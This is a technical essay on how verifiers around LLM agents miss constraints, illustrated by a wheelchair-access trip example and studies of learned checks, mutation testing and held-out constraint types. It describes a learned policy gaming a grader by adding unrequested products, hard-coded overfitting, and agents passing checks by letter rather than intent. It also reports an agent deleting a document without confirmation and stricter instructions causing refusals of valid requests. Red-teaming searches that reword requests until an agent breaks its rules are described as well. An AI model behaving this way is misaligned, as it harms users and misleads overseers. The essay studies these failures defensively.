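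The judge can identify a violated constraint in its reasoning without reflecting it in the score. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One attempt succeeded. In the other, the agent never compared the original and new queries on the original database. It took its reference output from a copy to which it had added indexes, and its final query failed the hidden test. Gemini's written reasoning identified this as a violation of an implicit constraint, yet on a conventional five-point scale, it gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 evaluations. With weighted averages on a 20-level scale, the successful attempt scored higher in 77 evaluations and the unsuccessful one in 23.

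A program could run both queries on the original database and compare the results. The check would take about five minutes because the original query is slow, but the program would apply the constraint the same way each time. A wrapper could therefore use a model to identify constraints and, wherever suitable data exist, use programs to check them.

Kwok and colleagues' judge also ranks attempts instead of accepting or rejecting them. When it chose among five attempts for each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect selection, which picks a successful attempt whenever there is one, would have given 92.1%. But if all five itineraries used hotels with steps, the judge would still return one. To reject all five, a wrapper would need a minimum score, and someone would have to test how reliably that score separates acceptable from unacceptable work.

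### When the agent and the verifier miss the same requirement

A wrapper may use the same model for the agent and for writing or running the verifier. If the model doesn't connect "uses a wheelchair" with the hotel entrance when it plans the trip, it may not make the connection when it writes the checks. The chance that both miss the requirement is:

P(both miss) = P(agent misses) × P(verifier misses given that the agent missed)

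Suppose the agent and the verifier each miss the need for step-free access in 20% of trips. If their omissions are independent, both miss it in 4% of trips. If the verifier misses it in 80% of the cases where the agent does, both miss it in 16%. Testing the verifier alone would not reveal the difference, because its miss rate is 20% either way.

Several results suggest that mistakes overlap, although the studies described here do not measure this conditional probability. In BOBA-Bench, the GPT models accepted their own wrong implementations more often than other models' wrong implementations. Part of this gap may exist because the other models' mistakes were easier to find. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, the same model wrote each patch and its test. The tests passed many wrong patches, but another model's tests might have passed as many.

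MANTRA provides some evidence in the other direction. GPT-5.4 wrote both the checks and the world models, and Anand and colleagues found no case in which it hallucinated similarly in both. This is weaker evidence about shared omissions, because a reviewer can detect an invented rule by comparing it with the manual but has to search the manual to find a rule missing from both.

The Veritas scores do not help much with this question either. Most of the attempts in that study were either reference solutions that the researchers had left intact, cut short or corrupted, or attempts containing no work. A missing line or an altered number is unlikely to resemble the mistakes a language model makes when it overlooks a requirement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real agents' attempts may be harder to judge.

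Using a different model for the verifier may reduce the overlap, although different models also share many errors. Giving the verifier information that the agent lacks could help more. A rule written by an accessibility specialist, for example, does not depend on either model producing it. But in a system like Veritas, the model still has to search the library for that rule, and a model that left access out of its trip planning may not search for the rule when writing the checks.

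## Learning new checks from past failures

A model that writes a verifier before a trip has to think of step-free access by itself. If a traveller arrives at a hotel with four steps and complains, the wrapper's designers learn of the missing requirement and can add a check for later trips. Several systems now automate this process. How much it helps with unanticipated constraints depends on whether the new check catches anything beyond the failure that prompted it.

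### From one complaint to a reusable check

To build a reliable check, the system needs records of both good and bad work. Suppose that after the complaint, staff phone the hotels from 200 past bookings and find that 80 have steps at the entrance. A model then proposes a check that rejects any hotel whose description mentions steps or stairs. The system replays the check on the 200 saved records, without running the agent again. The check flags 55 hotels, of which 44 have steps at the entrance. The other 11 don't, but their descriptions include phrases like "just steps from the beach".

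```
precision = correctly flagged / all flagged       = 44/55 = 0.80
recall    = correctly flagged / all violations    = 44/80 = 0.55
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.65
```

Precision is low when many of a check's rejections are mistaken, and recall is low when it misses many violations. F1 combines them into one number that is high only if both are high.

If the scores are good enough, the system adds the check to the wrapper. Otherwise, it sends the errors back to the model as counterexamples. In this case, the counterexamples would be the 11 beach hotels and the 36 hotels whose steps the check missed. The model might then rewrite the check to read an accessibility field in the hotel database instead of the description.

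A check with these scores passes 145 hotels, of which 36 (25%) have steps, compared with 40% of all the hotels. Its rejections are usually worth acting on, but a pass is weak evidence that the traveller can get in.

Replaying a recorded run takes little compute, but it can't show what the agent would do after a rejection. Running the agent again may not show this either, because its behaviour varies from run to run. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a method between the two, which runs new code at chosen points of a recorded run and takes everything else from the record. On six recorded failures, a full replay made no model calls and reproduced each run identically 20 times.

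Some failures need a different repair because the fault lies in a tool description or the stopping rule. In *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace each failure to a step in the run and to the part of the harness that shaped it. They accept a patch only if it reduces the diagnosed flaw without causing unacceptable regressions. Across four benchmarks, their method improved on the initial harnesses by 6.3% to 18.4%.

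### One verifier for each known constraint

*SBCO* (Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns both verifiers and a repair policy, the code that decides what to do when a verifier finds a fault. The system starts from an agent's ordinary runs on a benchmark and learns from the grader's records of which constraints each plan met or broke.

For each constraint, a model first writes a description of the verifier's inputs, outputs and meaning, then the code. SBCO scores the code against the grader's records, and a critic model suggests revisions. After up to five revisions without an acceptable verifier, the critic can propose a new strategy, at most twice, or conclude that the available data do not contain the answer. A verifier enters the bank, the set that the policy may use, only if its precision is at least 0.80 and its recall is at least 0.55.

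SBCO then holds the bank fixed and improves the agent's prompt and the repair policy, guided by the benchmark score. It alternates between the two stages for up to three rounds, and can reopen a verifier if the policy stage exposes a problem with it.

The SBCO experiments used GPT-5.4-mini as the agent on *DeepPlanning*, which has 120 travel and 120 shopping tasks. They compared SBCO with a customised version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a method that generates many modified agents and keeps the best.

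| | Agent alone | Customised Huxley-Gödel Machine | SBCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel: composite score | 76 | 83 | 84 |
| Travel: case accuracy | 28% | 30% | 30% |
| Shopping: match score | 83 | 91 | 94 |
| Shopping: case accuracy | 50% | 70% | 79% |
| Plans generated while learning (travel / shopping) | – | 4,000 / 4,000 | 733 / 989 |

The composite score gives partial credit. Half of it depends on eight areas of common sense, such as opening hours and correct costs, and the other half on whether the plan meets all the user's requirements. A plan that meets all those requirements but fails in one of the eight areas scores 94 out of 100. Case accuracy counts only plans with no faults. SBCO raised the composite travel score by 8 points, but case accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points.

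### Which constraints SBCO learned to check

| Constraint | Precision | Recall | F1 | Meets both floors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip is within budget | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Hotel is the highest rated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Product suits the season | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Transfer time is reasonable | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 | No |
| Cart has no unrequested products (hardest tasks) | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.23 | No |
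| Restaurant is the closest to an attraction | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |

SBCO did well on lookups, thresholds and simple rankings. It failed on the closest-restaurant constraint because its data had no field for the distance between two places. "Reasonable" transfer time was hard because the grader's records did not show how much time counted as reasonable.

Kulkarni and colleagues report that 86% of the gains came from verifiers with an F1 of at least 0.80, but give no breakdown. Their error analysis is broadly consistent with that figure. In the travel tasks, four constraints with precise, admitted verifiers account for about 15 net corrections, and about 3 more occurred by accident on two constraints the policy did not repair directly.

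The 86% is also partly a result of SBCO's design, which excludes the least reliable verifiers so they cannot trigger repairs. The travel policy is stricter and acts on a verifier for a user's requirement only if that verifier's precision is at least 0.98. The percentage shows where the gains came from among constraints the benchmark lists, and does not measure how much an unlisted constraint matters.

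The gate protects good plans from needless changes, but it leaves constraints without a reliable verifier unchecked. Unlike constraints that nobody thought of, these constraints are known, so a wrapper could list them for the user.

SBCO also receives the constraint types and a description of each in advance, so it learns how to check those constraints but not which others exist. DeepPlanning's grader has no category for step-free access, so SBCO would never learn a verifier for it, even if half the hotels had steps.

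The final scores include the tasks SBCO trained on, so Kulkarni and colleagues compare scores on training and validation tasks. The travel scores were 84.3 on training tasks and 83.9 on validation tasks, and the shopping scores were 93.7 and 94.8. The small gaps suggest that SBCO did not memorise individual trips. But SBCO also used the validation tasks, which draw on the same pool of constraint types as the training tasks, so the comparison tests new trips rather than new constraints.

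Two 2026 papers give reason to be cautious about scores like these. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* trained and selected harnesses on 55 Terminal-Bench tasks and found no significant gain on 34 others. *Harness-Delta Attribution* attributes an average of 89% of the gains from evolved harnesses to overfitting, such as hard-coded solutions. Testing on held-out tasks can fail to reveal this overfitting if those tasks were built the same way as the training tasks.

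### A policy that exploited the grader

SBCO's shopping policy adds missing products to the cart but never removes any. DeepPlanning's match score is the share of requested products that are in the cart, so extra products do not lower it. If three products are requested, a cart with those three and ten others scores 100%. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser exploited this gap in the score.

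The verifiers for unrequested products were among those that failed the gate, so nothing in the bank discouraged the policy from buying too much. Case accuracy, which DeepPlanning defines as requiring an exact match, also rose, suggesting that many additions were correct. But a user who pays for unwanted products would consider the rule against them as important as the others. If the grader doesn't check a constraint, a system that learns from its score can end up breaking that constraint more often.

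### Learning without a list of constraints

A designer can label each output as correct or incorrect overall instead of naming the constraints. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) has a model find between one and six small Python checks that together predict whether an output is correct. A critic examines outputs that the checks wrongly passed or failed. Another model call then adds, removes or changes checks, and the system keeps the set that best predicts the labels.

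On a benchmark of complex function calls, the search improved GPT-5.4's checks from an F1 of 30.1 to 85.1 (out of 100) at predicting which of GPT-4.1's answers were correct. It did not change their score of 49.7 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers to the same tasks. The checks that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for an instruction-following benchmark transferred better, scoring 81.5 on GPT-4.1's answers and 79.5 on Flash-Lite's.

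This approach could in principle learn the rule about hotel entrances from trips marked good or bad, but only if someone marks trips with inaccessible hotels as bad. If the labels come from a grader that checks only dates, budget and room rules, even the best possible set of checks will cover only those three.

### Rules that block harmful actions

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns guards instead of checks on finished work. Its main example comes from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. To measure an object's temperature, an agent must select the thermometer before the object, and the wrong order can end the task immediately.

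A model analyzes failed and successful runs, then fills in a form that a fixed program compiles into a guard. The form has six types of rule. Three enforce an order between two actions, block an action that has just had no effect, and forbid returning to certain places. The other three prevent repeating an effect that has already occurred, replace vague references with the item the goal implies, and limit choices to items that fit the goal.

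MetaAct replays the guard on recorded runs and admits it only if all three conditions hold:

```
failed runs in which it blocks an action       ≥ 30%
useful actions that it blocks                  ≤ 15%
actions in successful runs that it blocks      ≤ 10%
```

An action counts as useful if it changed what the agent observed and came from a run that succeeded or scored well enough. If a guard fails the test, the model receives the useful actions the guard blocked and the wasted ones it missed, then tries again, for up to three rounds.

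In an early experiment on WebShop, a simulated online shop, researchers gave the model only failed runs. The resulting guard wrongly blocked actions in 61.4% of successful runs. An agent searches for products whether it succeeds or fails, so failed runs alone don't show which actions caused the failure.

Replay removed much of this harm. On held-out ScienceWorld runs, the rate of harmful blocking was 6.5% for guards that passed the replay test and 23.1% for those that failed it. Removing the test raised the guards' coverage of failures from 21% to 43%, but the average task score fell from 50.8 to 48.4.

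With the guards, the share of runs that broke a target rule fell from 70% to 0% on ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% on WebShop. Putting the same rules in the prompt barely changed these rates. However, the researchers used the learned guards themselves to count violations, so near-zero rates are expected. The task scores are better evidence because the environments calculate them separately. They rose by about 10 points on ScienceWorld and 8 on WebShop.

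MetaAct admitted rules for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 task types. Most of the rejected guards blocked nothing in the failed runs, even though the model had described a fault. Adding a rule type for one common diagnosis did not increase the number of task types covered. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the agent failed so rarely that MetaAct learned no rules.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues chose the six rule types from failures they saw during development. The rules can read the goal and the agent's history, but none looks up facts in a hotel database. A guard could therefore stop the agent from booking the same inaccessible hotel twice in a row but could not express the rule that makes the hotel unsuitable.

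### Whether lessons carry over to new tasks

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that learn from failures also get better at other tasks. The three systems studied store lessons as notes, as a skill document or as guidance in the harness. These lessons advise the agent rather than block its actions, so the study is indirect evidence about learned checks. But it does distinguish fixing an old failure from succeeding at a new task.

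The four environments are ALFWorld, WebShop, τ²-Bench-Verified and WebArena-Verified. τ²-Bench-Verified is a corrected version of a customer-service benchmark, and WebArena-Verified is a corrected version of a set of tasks on working websites. In the main experiment, each agent worked through tasks that its model had already failed three times. It learned only from failures and saw no official verdict. The agent then retried the original tasks and attempted unseen ones.

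The agents repaired some of their old failures but rarely improved on new tasks. On the website tasks, they recovered 3.5% to 15.4% of the original failures, but most configurations ended at or below their initial success rate on unseen tasks. With Qwen3.5-4B, success on unseen tasks from a Reddit-style forum fell from 7 of 27 to 2 of 27. Some configurations did improve, including Qwen3.5-27B, whose WebShop score rose from 21.6 to 32.2 with the skill document. Extending the ALFWorld sequence to 800 tasks did not produce lasting gains.

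Misdiagnosis was part of the problem. Human reviewers found that 25% to 53% of the updates they examined named the wrong cause, depending on the model, system and environment. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps. It then recorded a lesson that described the exhaustive search as a success.

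When the researchers kept only lessons that people had verified as correct, agents succeeded on slightly more of the tasks they had previously failed in all five configurations tested. But in four of the five, they did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. The verified lessons were still tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

The researchers also varied what Qwen3.5-27B could learn from.

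| Learning condition | Effect on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Failures only, without official verdicts | Little gain, and sometimes a loss |
| Failures with official feedback on the outcome and unmet requirements | Some improvement, but limited |
| Failures, with up to 20 extra turns to investigate each one | Some improvement, but limited |
| A mixture of failures and successes | Larger gains in general |
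| Successes only | The largest gains |

The second condition is closest to a wrapper with an accurate verifier, and its modest result suggests that knowing which requirement failed is not enough to produce a general lesson. The advantage of successful runs fits MetaAct's results on WebShop. But the successful runs came from tasks the model could already solve, so the conditions differ in task difficulty as well as feedback.

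An executable check has an advantage over a written lesson because a system can replay the check on good and bad records and reject some wrong diagnoses. But replay can't show that the check will catch a different form of the same problem unless the records contain that form.

### One fix at a time

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026), a case study by one user, shows how narrow such checks can be. It records 118 failures by coding agents in a personal repository, nearly all of them over six weeks. The largest group was 48 cases of documentation that no longer matched the files.

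The first new check covered files that must change together. Outdated counts of skills and scripts then appeared, and after a check was added for those, references to scripts under their old names appeared. Each time, a kind of outdated statement that the latest check did not cover appeared within one to nine days. Two later audits found 38 more outdated statements. The checks could still help, though. When agents repeated one old task without the check for counts, they left a wrong count in all three runs. With the check, both runs that attempted the task ended with correct counts.

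A guard against a destructive command missed the command when an extra option came before the key words, and it also blocked a harmless edit that quoted the command. In another incident, an agent removed a personal identifier from a file, then wrote the identifier into the log entry about its removal. The scanner for secrets did not check that log.

Old checks can also become unnecessary. In three other replayed tasks, a newer model did not make the original mistake with or without the fix. Each condition had only three runs, so the mistakes may just be rare, and two of those tests never reached the point where the check would have mattered. Even so, it is sensible to record which model made a check necessary and to retest the check after an upgrade, since an unnecessary check can still reject good work.

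### Violations that nobody notices

All these methods need something other than the new check to detect the first violation. SBCO uses DeepPlanning's grader, AutoPyVerifier uses labels for finished work, and MetaAct uses the environment's score. The agents in Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' study learn from runs that an official evaluator marked as failures. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's record of failures draws on logs and audits, and omits minor mistakes corrected in conversation. In the trip example, the hotel passes the wrapper's checks, so learning can begin only after a traveller meets the steps and reports them, or someone inspects the booking.

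Unnoticed violations can also keep the system from admitting the right check. Suppose 40 of 100 accepted trips use hotels with steps, but only 10 travellers complain. The system records the other 30 trips as successes. A perfect check for step-free access would flag all 40, and replay would count 30 of those flags as mistakes. The check's measured precision would be 10/40, or 0.25, which is below SBCO's floor of 0.80, so the system would discard it.

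For a perfect check, measured precision equals the share of violations that people have reported. At least 80% of the inaccessible bookings would need a complaint before such a check could pass the 80% precision floor. A designer can reduce this problem by treating trips without a complaint as unknown instead of successful, and by having a person inspect a sample of the trips a new check flags before counting them as false positives.

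## Finding and reporting what a verifier does not cover

A designer can look for gaps in a verifier before deployment, rather than waiting for a traveller to discover four steps at a hotel entrance. They can give the verifier work that breaks a known constraint and see whether it rejects the work. They can also delete a check to see whether any test fails, or set aside whole types of constraint while building the wrapper and use them only for testing.

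### Planting a violation of each constraint

The designer starts with an itinerary that meets every constraint on their list, then makes one copy for each constraint and breaks only that constraint in it. The verifier from the trip example, which checks dates, budget and room rules, would give these results.

| Planted change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Pass |
| The second night moves to the following week | Fail (dates) |
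| An extra dinner takes the total to $1,540 | Fail (budget) |
| The room holds only one person | Fail (room rules) |
| The hotel has four steps, with the same price and room type | Pass |

The last row shows the missing check. Each change must violate only one constraint. If the hotel with steps also cost $300 more, the budget check would reject the trip, and the designer might wrongly conclude that the verifier checks accessibility. The test should therefore compare the failure the verifier reports with the one the designer introduced.

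The test also needs valid itineraries, because a verifier that rejects everything would catch every planted violation. Yin and colleagues tested verifiers written by 19 models on 3,427 invalid and 1,566 valid cases. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected an average of 79.2% to 96.3% of a task's invalid cases but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of its valid ones.

Designers also tend to plant the errors they already had in mind when they wrote the checks. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reduces this bias by hiding the checker from five coding agents. The agents saw a task's stated purpose and the finished work, and had to make an edit that met the letter of the requirements but defeated their intent. In legal documents, they kept a required heading and negated the obligation beneath it. In other tasks, they deleted an item that broke a rule instead of correcting it, which passes any check that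 only examines the remaining items. A travel-planning agent could likewise pass a check on museum opening hours by dropping the museum from the itinerary.

A planted fault can also reveal that an existing check does nothing. *Text2NGAC* (2026) uses several language models to extract access-control policies. Its verifier missed every planted fault of one kind, then caught them all after a patch. The developers had released the original version without noticing the gap.

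Planting shows whether a verifier recognises a violation, but not whether ordinary requests lead the agent to commit one. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched for such requests by testing 402 skills (packages of instructions and programs that extend an agent) against each skill's own safety rules. Their system turns each rule into a forbidden path, such as a user's request leading to a deletion without confirmation. It then rewords harmless requests until the agent follows that path or the search ends.

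The search found violations in 120 of the skills. One skill required the user's confirmation for deletions "in interactive mode". When told to delete a document, the agent decided that this mode did not apply and deleted the document without asking for confirmation.

### Deleting a check to see whether any test notices

Suppose the designers add a check for step-free access and later disable it by accident in an update. A good test suite would catch the mistake. They can find out whether theirs would by disabling the check on purpose and seeing whether any test fails, a technique called mutation testing.

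*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) examines what Hill's own program, which verifies the evidence files behind published results, fails to catch. An outside engineer had shown that the program could accept a false total. The stated total was 9,999 verdicts, but the evidence contained 3. When the engineer replaced the evidence with an empty value, the program had nothing to compare the total with, so it found no mismatch and passed the results.

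After repairing this fault, Hill took the 112 statements that can make the program refuse a set of files and disabled them one at a time. For 75 of them, every test still passed.

| Version of the program and its tests | Disabled statements that a test noticed |
|---|---|
| After the repair | 37 of 112 |
| After fixing four more faults that Hill found by hand | 39 of 119 |
| After testing the rejection statements systematically | 112 of 119 |
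| Later version | 146 of 146 |

Fixing the four faults barely improved the tests. It added seven rejection statements, of which the tests covered two, and it left coverage of the original 112 unchanged. The later rise in coverage is partly a result of the method, as Hill acknowledges, because he wrote the new tests to exercise the statements he was counting. He also measured only one program, his own.

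Even a result of 146 out of 146 does not show whether any checks are missing. One of the four faults involved a requirement for which the program had no rejection statement, so there was nothing to disable.

Tests of a guard have to attempt the action it forbids. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) found that tests which only request permitted actions do not reliably detect when a restriction disappears. The best of its comparison test suites detected 71.7% of all the changes the researchers made.

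An overall pass rate can also hide a deleted rule. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) deletes the 24-hour cancellation rule from an airline agent's policy, which can affect only scenarios that reach the rule. If b of those scenarios passed before the deletion and the suite contains N scenarios, the deletion can lower the pass rate by at most:

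b / N

With 3 such scenarios in a suite of 90, the largest possible drop is 3.3 percentage points, which random variation between runs could easily hide. The designer should therefore look at the cancellation scenarios separately.

### Holding out whole types of constraint

Planting a violation requires someone to think of the constraint first. To estimate how a wrapper handles constraints its designers did not foresee, someone else has to choose some constraint types and hide them from the designers until the wrapper is finished.

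*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind for models, called IFBench. An older benchmark, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint on a model's answer, such as a maximum number of sentences, and a short program checks each one. IFBench adds 58 new types, such as writing two statements for every question, and applies them to 300 prompts. The researchers wrote another 29 types for training, separate from the 58 test types. They also used unreleased prompts so that models could not have trained on them.

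Training one small model on the IFEval constraint types and the 29 new ones raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, so some of the skill carried over to types it had not been trained on, but much did not. Pyatkin and colleagues also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so novelty does not explain the whole gap between the two benchmarks. The scores are from 2025 and do not describe current models.

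Three of their other findings matter for testing wrappers:

- The choice of held-out type affects the result. Leaving length or keyword constraints out of training lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter-case or formatting constraints barely changed it. A designer should hold out several types in turn.
- A familiar type can fail with unfamiliar values. Models did worse when the ranges used in training and testing did not overlap, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. A budget check developed on trips costing $1,000 to $2,000 therefore also needs a test at $300.
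- Better compliance can come at the expense of the task. The trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

IFBench measures whether a model follows unfamiliar constraints, but not whether a wrapper detects violations of them. To adapt it for wrappers, an evaluator would withhold one type of constraint from the wrapper's checks, prompts, rule library and records of past failures, but still have the grader check it. The test requests should also state or imply the constraint as real users do, so that a verifier written for each request has a fair chance of finding it.

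The table shows how an evaluator could report the results. The numbers are invented, and each row covers 100 requests. "Compliant" means the trip meets every constraint, including the held-out one.

| Constraints in the requests | Compliant without the wrapper | Accepted by the wrapper | Accepted and compliant | Compliant attempts wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known types, new trips | 57 | 90 | 86 | 3% |
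| New combinations of known types | 42 | 89 | 62 | 8% |
| New types | 30 | 90 | 45 | 3% |

The acceptance rate is almost the same in every row, and it is the only one of these figures in the wrapper's own log. For new types, half of the accepted trips break a constraint.

The wrapper still raises compliance on new types from 30 to 45, but repairs to dates and prices could account for the whole gain, so the evaluator should also score the held-out constraint alone. If half the trips have step-free access both with and without the wrapper, the verifier did not improve access.

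### Unseen faults in a computer network

In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026) used a similar three-way split to test verifiers. Ten models repaired simulated computer networks, issuing one command at a time. Each network had one or two of five types of fault, such as a disabled connection or a corrupted routing table. Before each command ran, the verifiers predicted whether the network would have more broken parts at some point within three commands. A replay of the network supplied the correct answer.

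The researchers trained the verifiers on signals from inside the agent's model and compared them with a baseline that used only visible information, such as the command, the network's condition and the model's confidence. The score is the chance that a verifier rates a randomly chosen harmful case as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows how far two of the verifiers scored above the baseline.

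| Test data | Verifier using attention patterns | Verifier using the model's middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes with known faults | +0.048 | +0.028 |
| New combinations of known faults | +0.044 | +0.015 |
| New fault types | +0.023 | −0.007 |

The attention-based verifier kept most of its advantage on new combinations but only about half on new fault types, where the advantage was barely distinguishable from zero. When the prediction extended to the end of the episode, the advantage was largest on new combinations and still smallest on new fault types.

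These margins don't show how much accuracy the verifiers lost, because the baseline may also have done worse on unfamiliar faults. The requirement stayed the same throughout, since a command that broke a working part counted as harmful whatever the original fault. The study therefore tests a known constraint in unfamiliar situations, which is an easier problem than handling a constraint the verifier has never represented, such as step-free access.

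### A requirement that reached only one product

A check can be correct but run in too few places. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* (2026) describes a demonstration agent for bank customer support. The agent had to verify authorisation before reading or changing any record marked as sensitive. A tested program enforced this for deposit accounts. The developers later added services for loans, brokerage records and client records, but those services never called the program.

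Microsoft found the gap with ASSERT, a tool that generates test conversations from the requirement itself and varies the product, the request and the pressure from the customer. A planted violation involving a deposit account would not have revealed the gap, because the program would have caught it. Deleting the program would have made its tests fail, which would have looked reassuring but would not have revealed the gap either.

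On 72 generated prompts, the original agent violated the requirement in 8% of cases. A stronger warning in its instructions lowered the rate to 6%, and a rule that checks each record's risk level, regardless of product, lowered it to 0%. None of the three versions refused legitimate requests. The test is small and synthetic, and Microsoft developed both the testing tool and the system that enforces the new rule. Even if all 72 prompts could have produced a violation, zero violations would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%.

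The new rule also covers future products if their records include a risk level. When that field is missing, the published code treats the record as standard risk and lets the agent proceed, so a new service that does not store risk levels would reopen the gap.

### A pass in which nothing was examined

A check can run in the right place and still examine nothing. Hill calls the result a vacuous pass. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes one in a release gate, a program that controls whether a new software version can go into use. The gate tested rules for detecting conditions in stored sensor readings. On one run, it completed neither of its two checks for false alarms and only six of its eight consistency checks because a database was not ready, but it still reported a pass after 48 seconds.

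The gate counted violations only among checks that had produced a result, and passed if there were none. Checks that failed to run therefore could not count against the release. A second rule failed only on "false", so it passed when there was no answer. The fault lasted about two weeks, during which builds appeared to succeed.

The `check_entrances` function described earlier has the same weakness, because it returns "pass" for an itinerary with no hotel nights. A safer version changes the test for "unknown" so that it also compares the number of nights examined with the number required:

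```
if "unknown" in values or len(values) < nights_required:
    return "unverified"
```

The required number has to come from the request. If it came from the itinerary, an agent could avoid the check by leaving out a night.

Following the same principle, Jeon changed the gate to calculate from the check definitions how many checks should run, and to print that number beside the number that ran. Jeon also added a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The gate had been passing builds that ran only six of the eight consistency checks, and it failed the next one. Jeon recommends testing every such gate with an input on which no check can run.

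The repair ensures that the gate's checks run, but not that they work well. One detection rule was triggering by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points, and if it had stopped working, the repaired gate would not have reported the failure. Jeon removed identifying details from the account, so readers can't inspect the original system.

Knowing about the problem does little to prevent it. Jeon recorded eleven errors of the same general kind while working on the paper, including a checker that returned a pass without reading any files. Hill found seven cases where his own measuring tools reported success without measuring anything.

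### What a wrapper can do about a known gap

A wrapper can return a third verdict, "unchecked", for any constraint that it knows about but has no check for, or whose check could not reach a result. The verdicts combine in a fixed order:

```
if any constraint is "fail":          overall = "fail"
else if any constraint is "unchecked": overall = "unchecked"
else:                                  overall = "pass"
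```

After an "unchecked" verdict, the agent needs to obtain the missing evidence rather than attempt an ordinary repair, because the wrapper has found no fault to fix. Sometimes waiting is enough. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes verifiers that return "unknown" when a database may not yet show a recent change. Because these verifiers only read data, the wrapper can safely run them again.

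The wrapper should also list what it examined. In *VERAS*, each program that checks a solution records the kinds of constraint and the conditions it covers. A report on the trip might look like this:

| Constraint | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Pass | Two hotel nights, as requested |
| Budget | Pass | $1,420 against a limit of $1,500 |
| Room rules | Pass | Room holds two, minimum stay met |
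| Step-free entrance | Unchecked | Hotel record says "unknown" |
| Accessible bathroom | Unchecked | No data in the hotel records |

Such a list would include the requirements that Veritas leaves unchecked because no evidence can settle them, and the constraints for which SBCO could not learn a reliable verifier.

Asking the user helps when it is unclear what they need, such as whether they can manage one step or whether they need a bathroom with a roll-in shower. The user is less likely to know whether a particular hotel has a ramp, so the wrapper should ask the hotel.

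The safest response to an action the agent can't undo is to block it until someone resolves the gap. Developers can configure the response separately from the verdict. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses four verdicts: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. A configurable policy determines which verdicts block an action. A travel company could similarly allow an "unchecked" hotel in a draft itinerary but block payment for it.

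### Missed violations and needless stops

Blocking by default also stops acceptable work. Suppose 100 wheelchair users each choose a non-refundable hotel whose entrance is listed as "unknown", and 30 of the hotels have steps. The wrapper could respond in four ways:

- It could allow every booking.
- It could block every booking.
- It could use a model to read guest reviews and block the hotels that seem to have steps. Suppose the model flags 24 of the 30 inaccessible hotels and 14 of the 70 accessible ones.
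- It could have the agent phone each hotel and block the booking if nobody answers. Suppose 80 hotels answer correctly, and 6 of the 20 that do not answer have steps.

To compare these responses, let a needless stop cost 1 unit, an inaccessible booking 10 units and a phone call 0.1 units.

| Response | Inaccessible hotels booked | Accessible hotels blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 30 | 0 | 300 |
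| Block all | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Read reviews | 6 | 14 | 74 |
| Phone the hotels | 0 | 14 | 24 |

Phoning costs the least because it obtains the missing fact for most hotels. Reading reviews leads to 20 mistakes, compared with 70 for blocking everything, but it still costs slightly more than blocking because six travellers arrive at hotels they cannot enter.

If the only choices are to allow or to block, the decision depends on the chance p that the hotel is unsuitable, the harm H of a bad booking and the cost S of a needless stop. Blocking is cheaper on average when:

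pH > (1 − p)S

With H = 10 and S = 1, the wrapper should block whenever p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. For a free reservation that the traveller can cancel, H is much smaller and allowing the booking may be better.

A second test in Microsoft's account shows why designers need to measure both kinds of error. Some customers pressured the bank agent by claiming authority they had not proved, and no field in the data separated these requests from legitimate ones. In 120 generated cases, stricter instructions and a separate guard model each reduced violations to 0%, so counting only violations would have shown no difference between them. With the stricter instructions, however, the agent mishandled 47% of the cases that tested legitimate behaviour, for example by refusing a valid request. With the guard model, it mishandled 27%, the same as the original agent.

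### Constraints missing from the list

A wrapper can label a constraint "unchecked" only if the constraint is on its list. Let C again be all the constraints that apply to the task and K those that the verifier checks. Let L be the constraints that the wrapper has listed, whether or not it can check them:

K ⊆ L ⊆ C

The report can show which listed constraints the wrapper did not check (the gap between K and L), but not which applicable constraints it failed to list (the gap between L and C). Suppose seven constraints apply to the trip. The wrapper lists five and checks three, so it reports two as unchecked. The other two, perhaps step-free access at the station and the museum, are missing from the report. If the wrapper overlooks the remark about the wheelchair, it lists only dates, budget and room rules. All three pass, so the overall verdict is "pass" even though the wrapper has a third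 verdict available.

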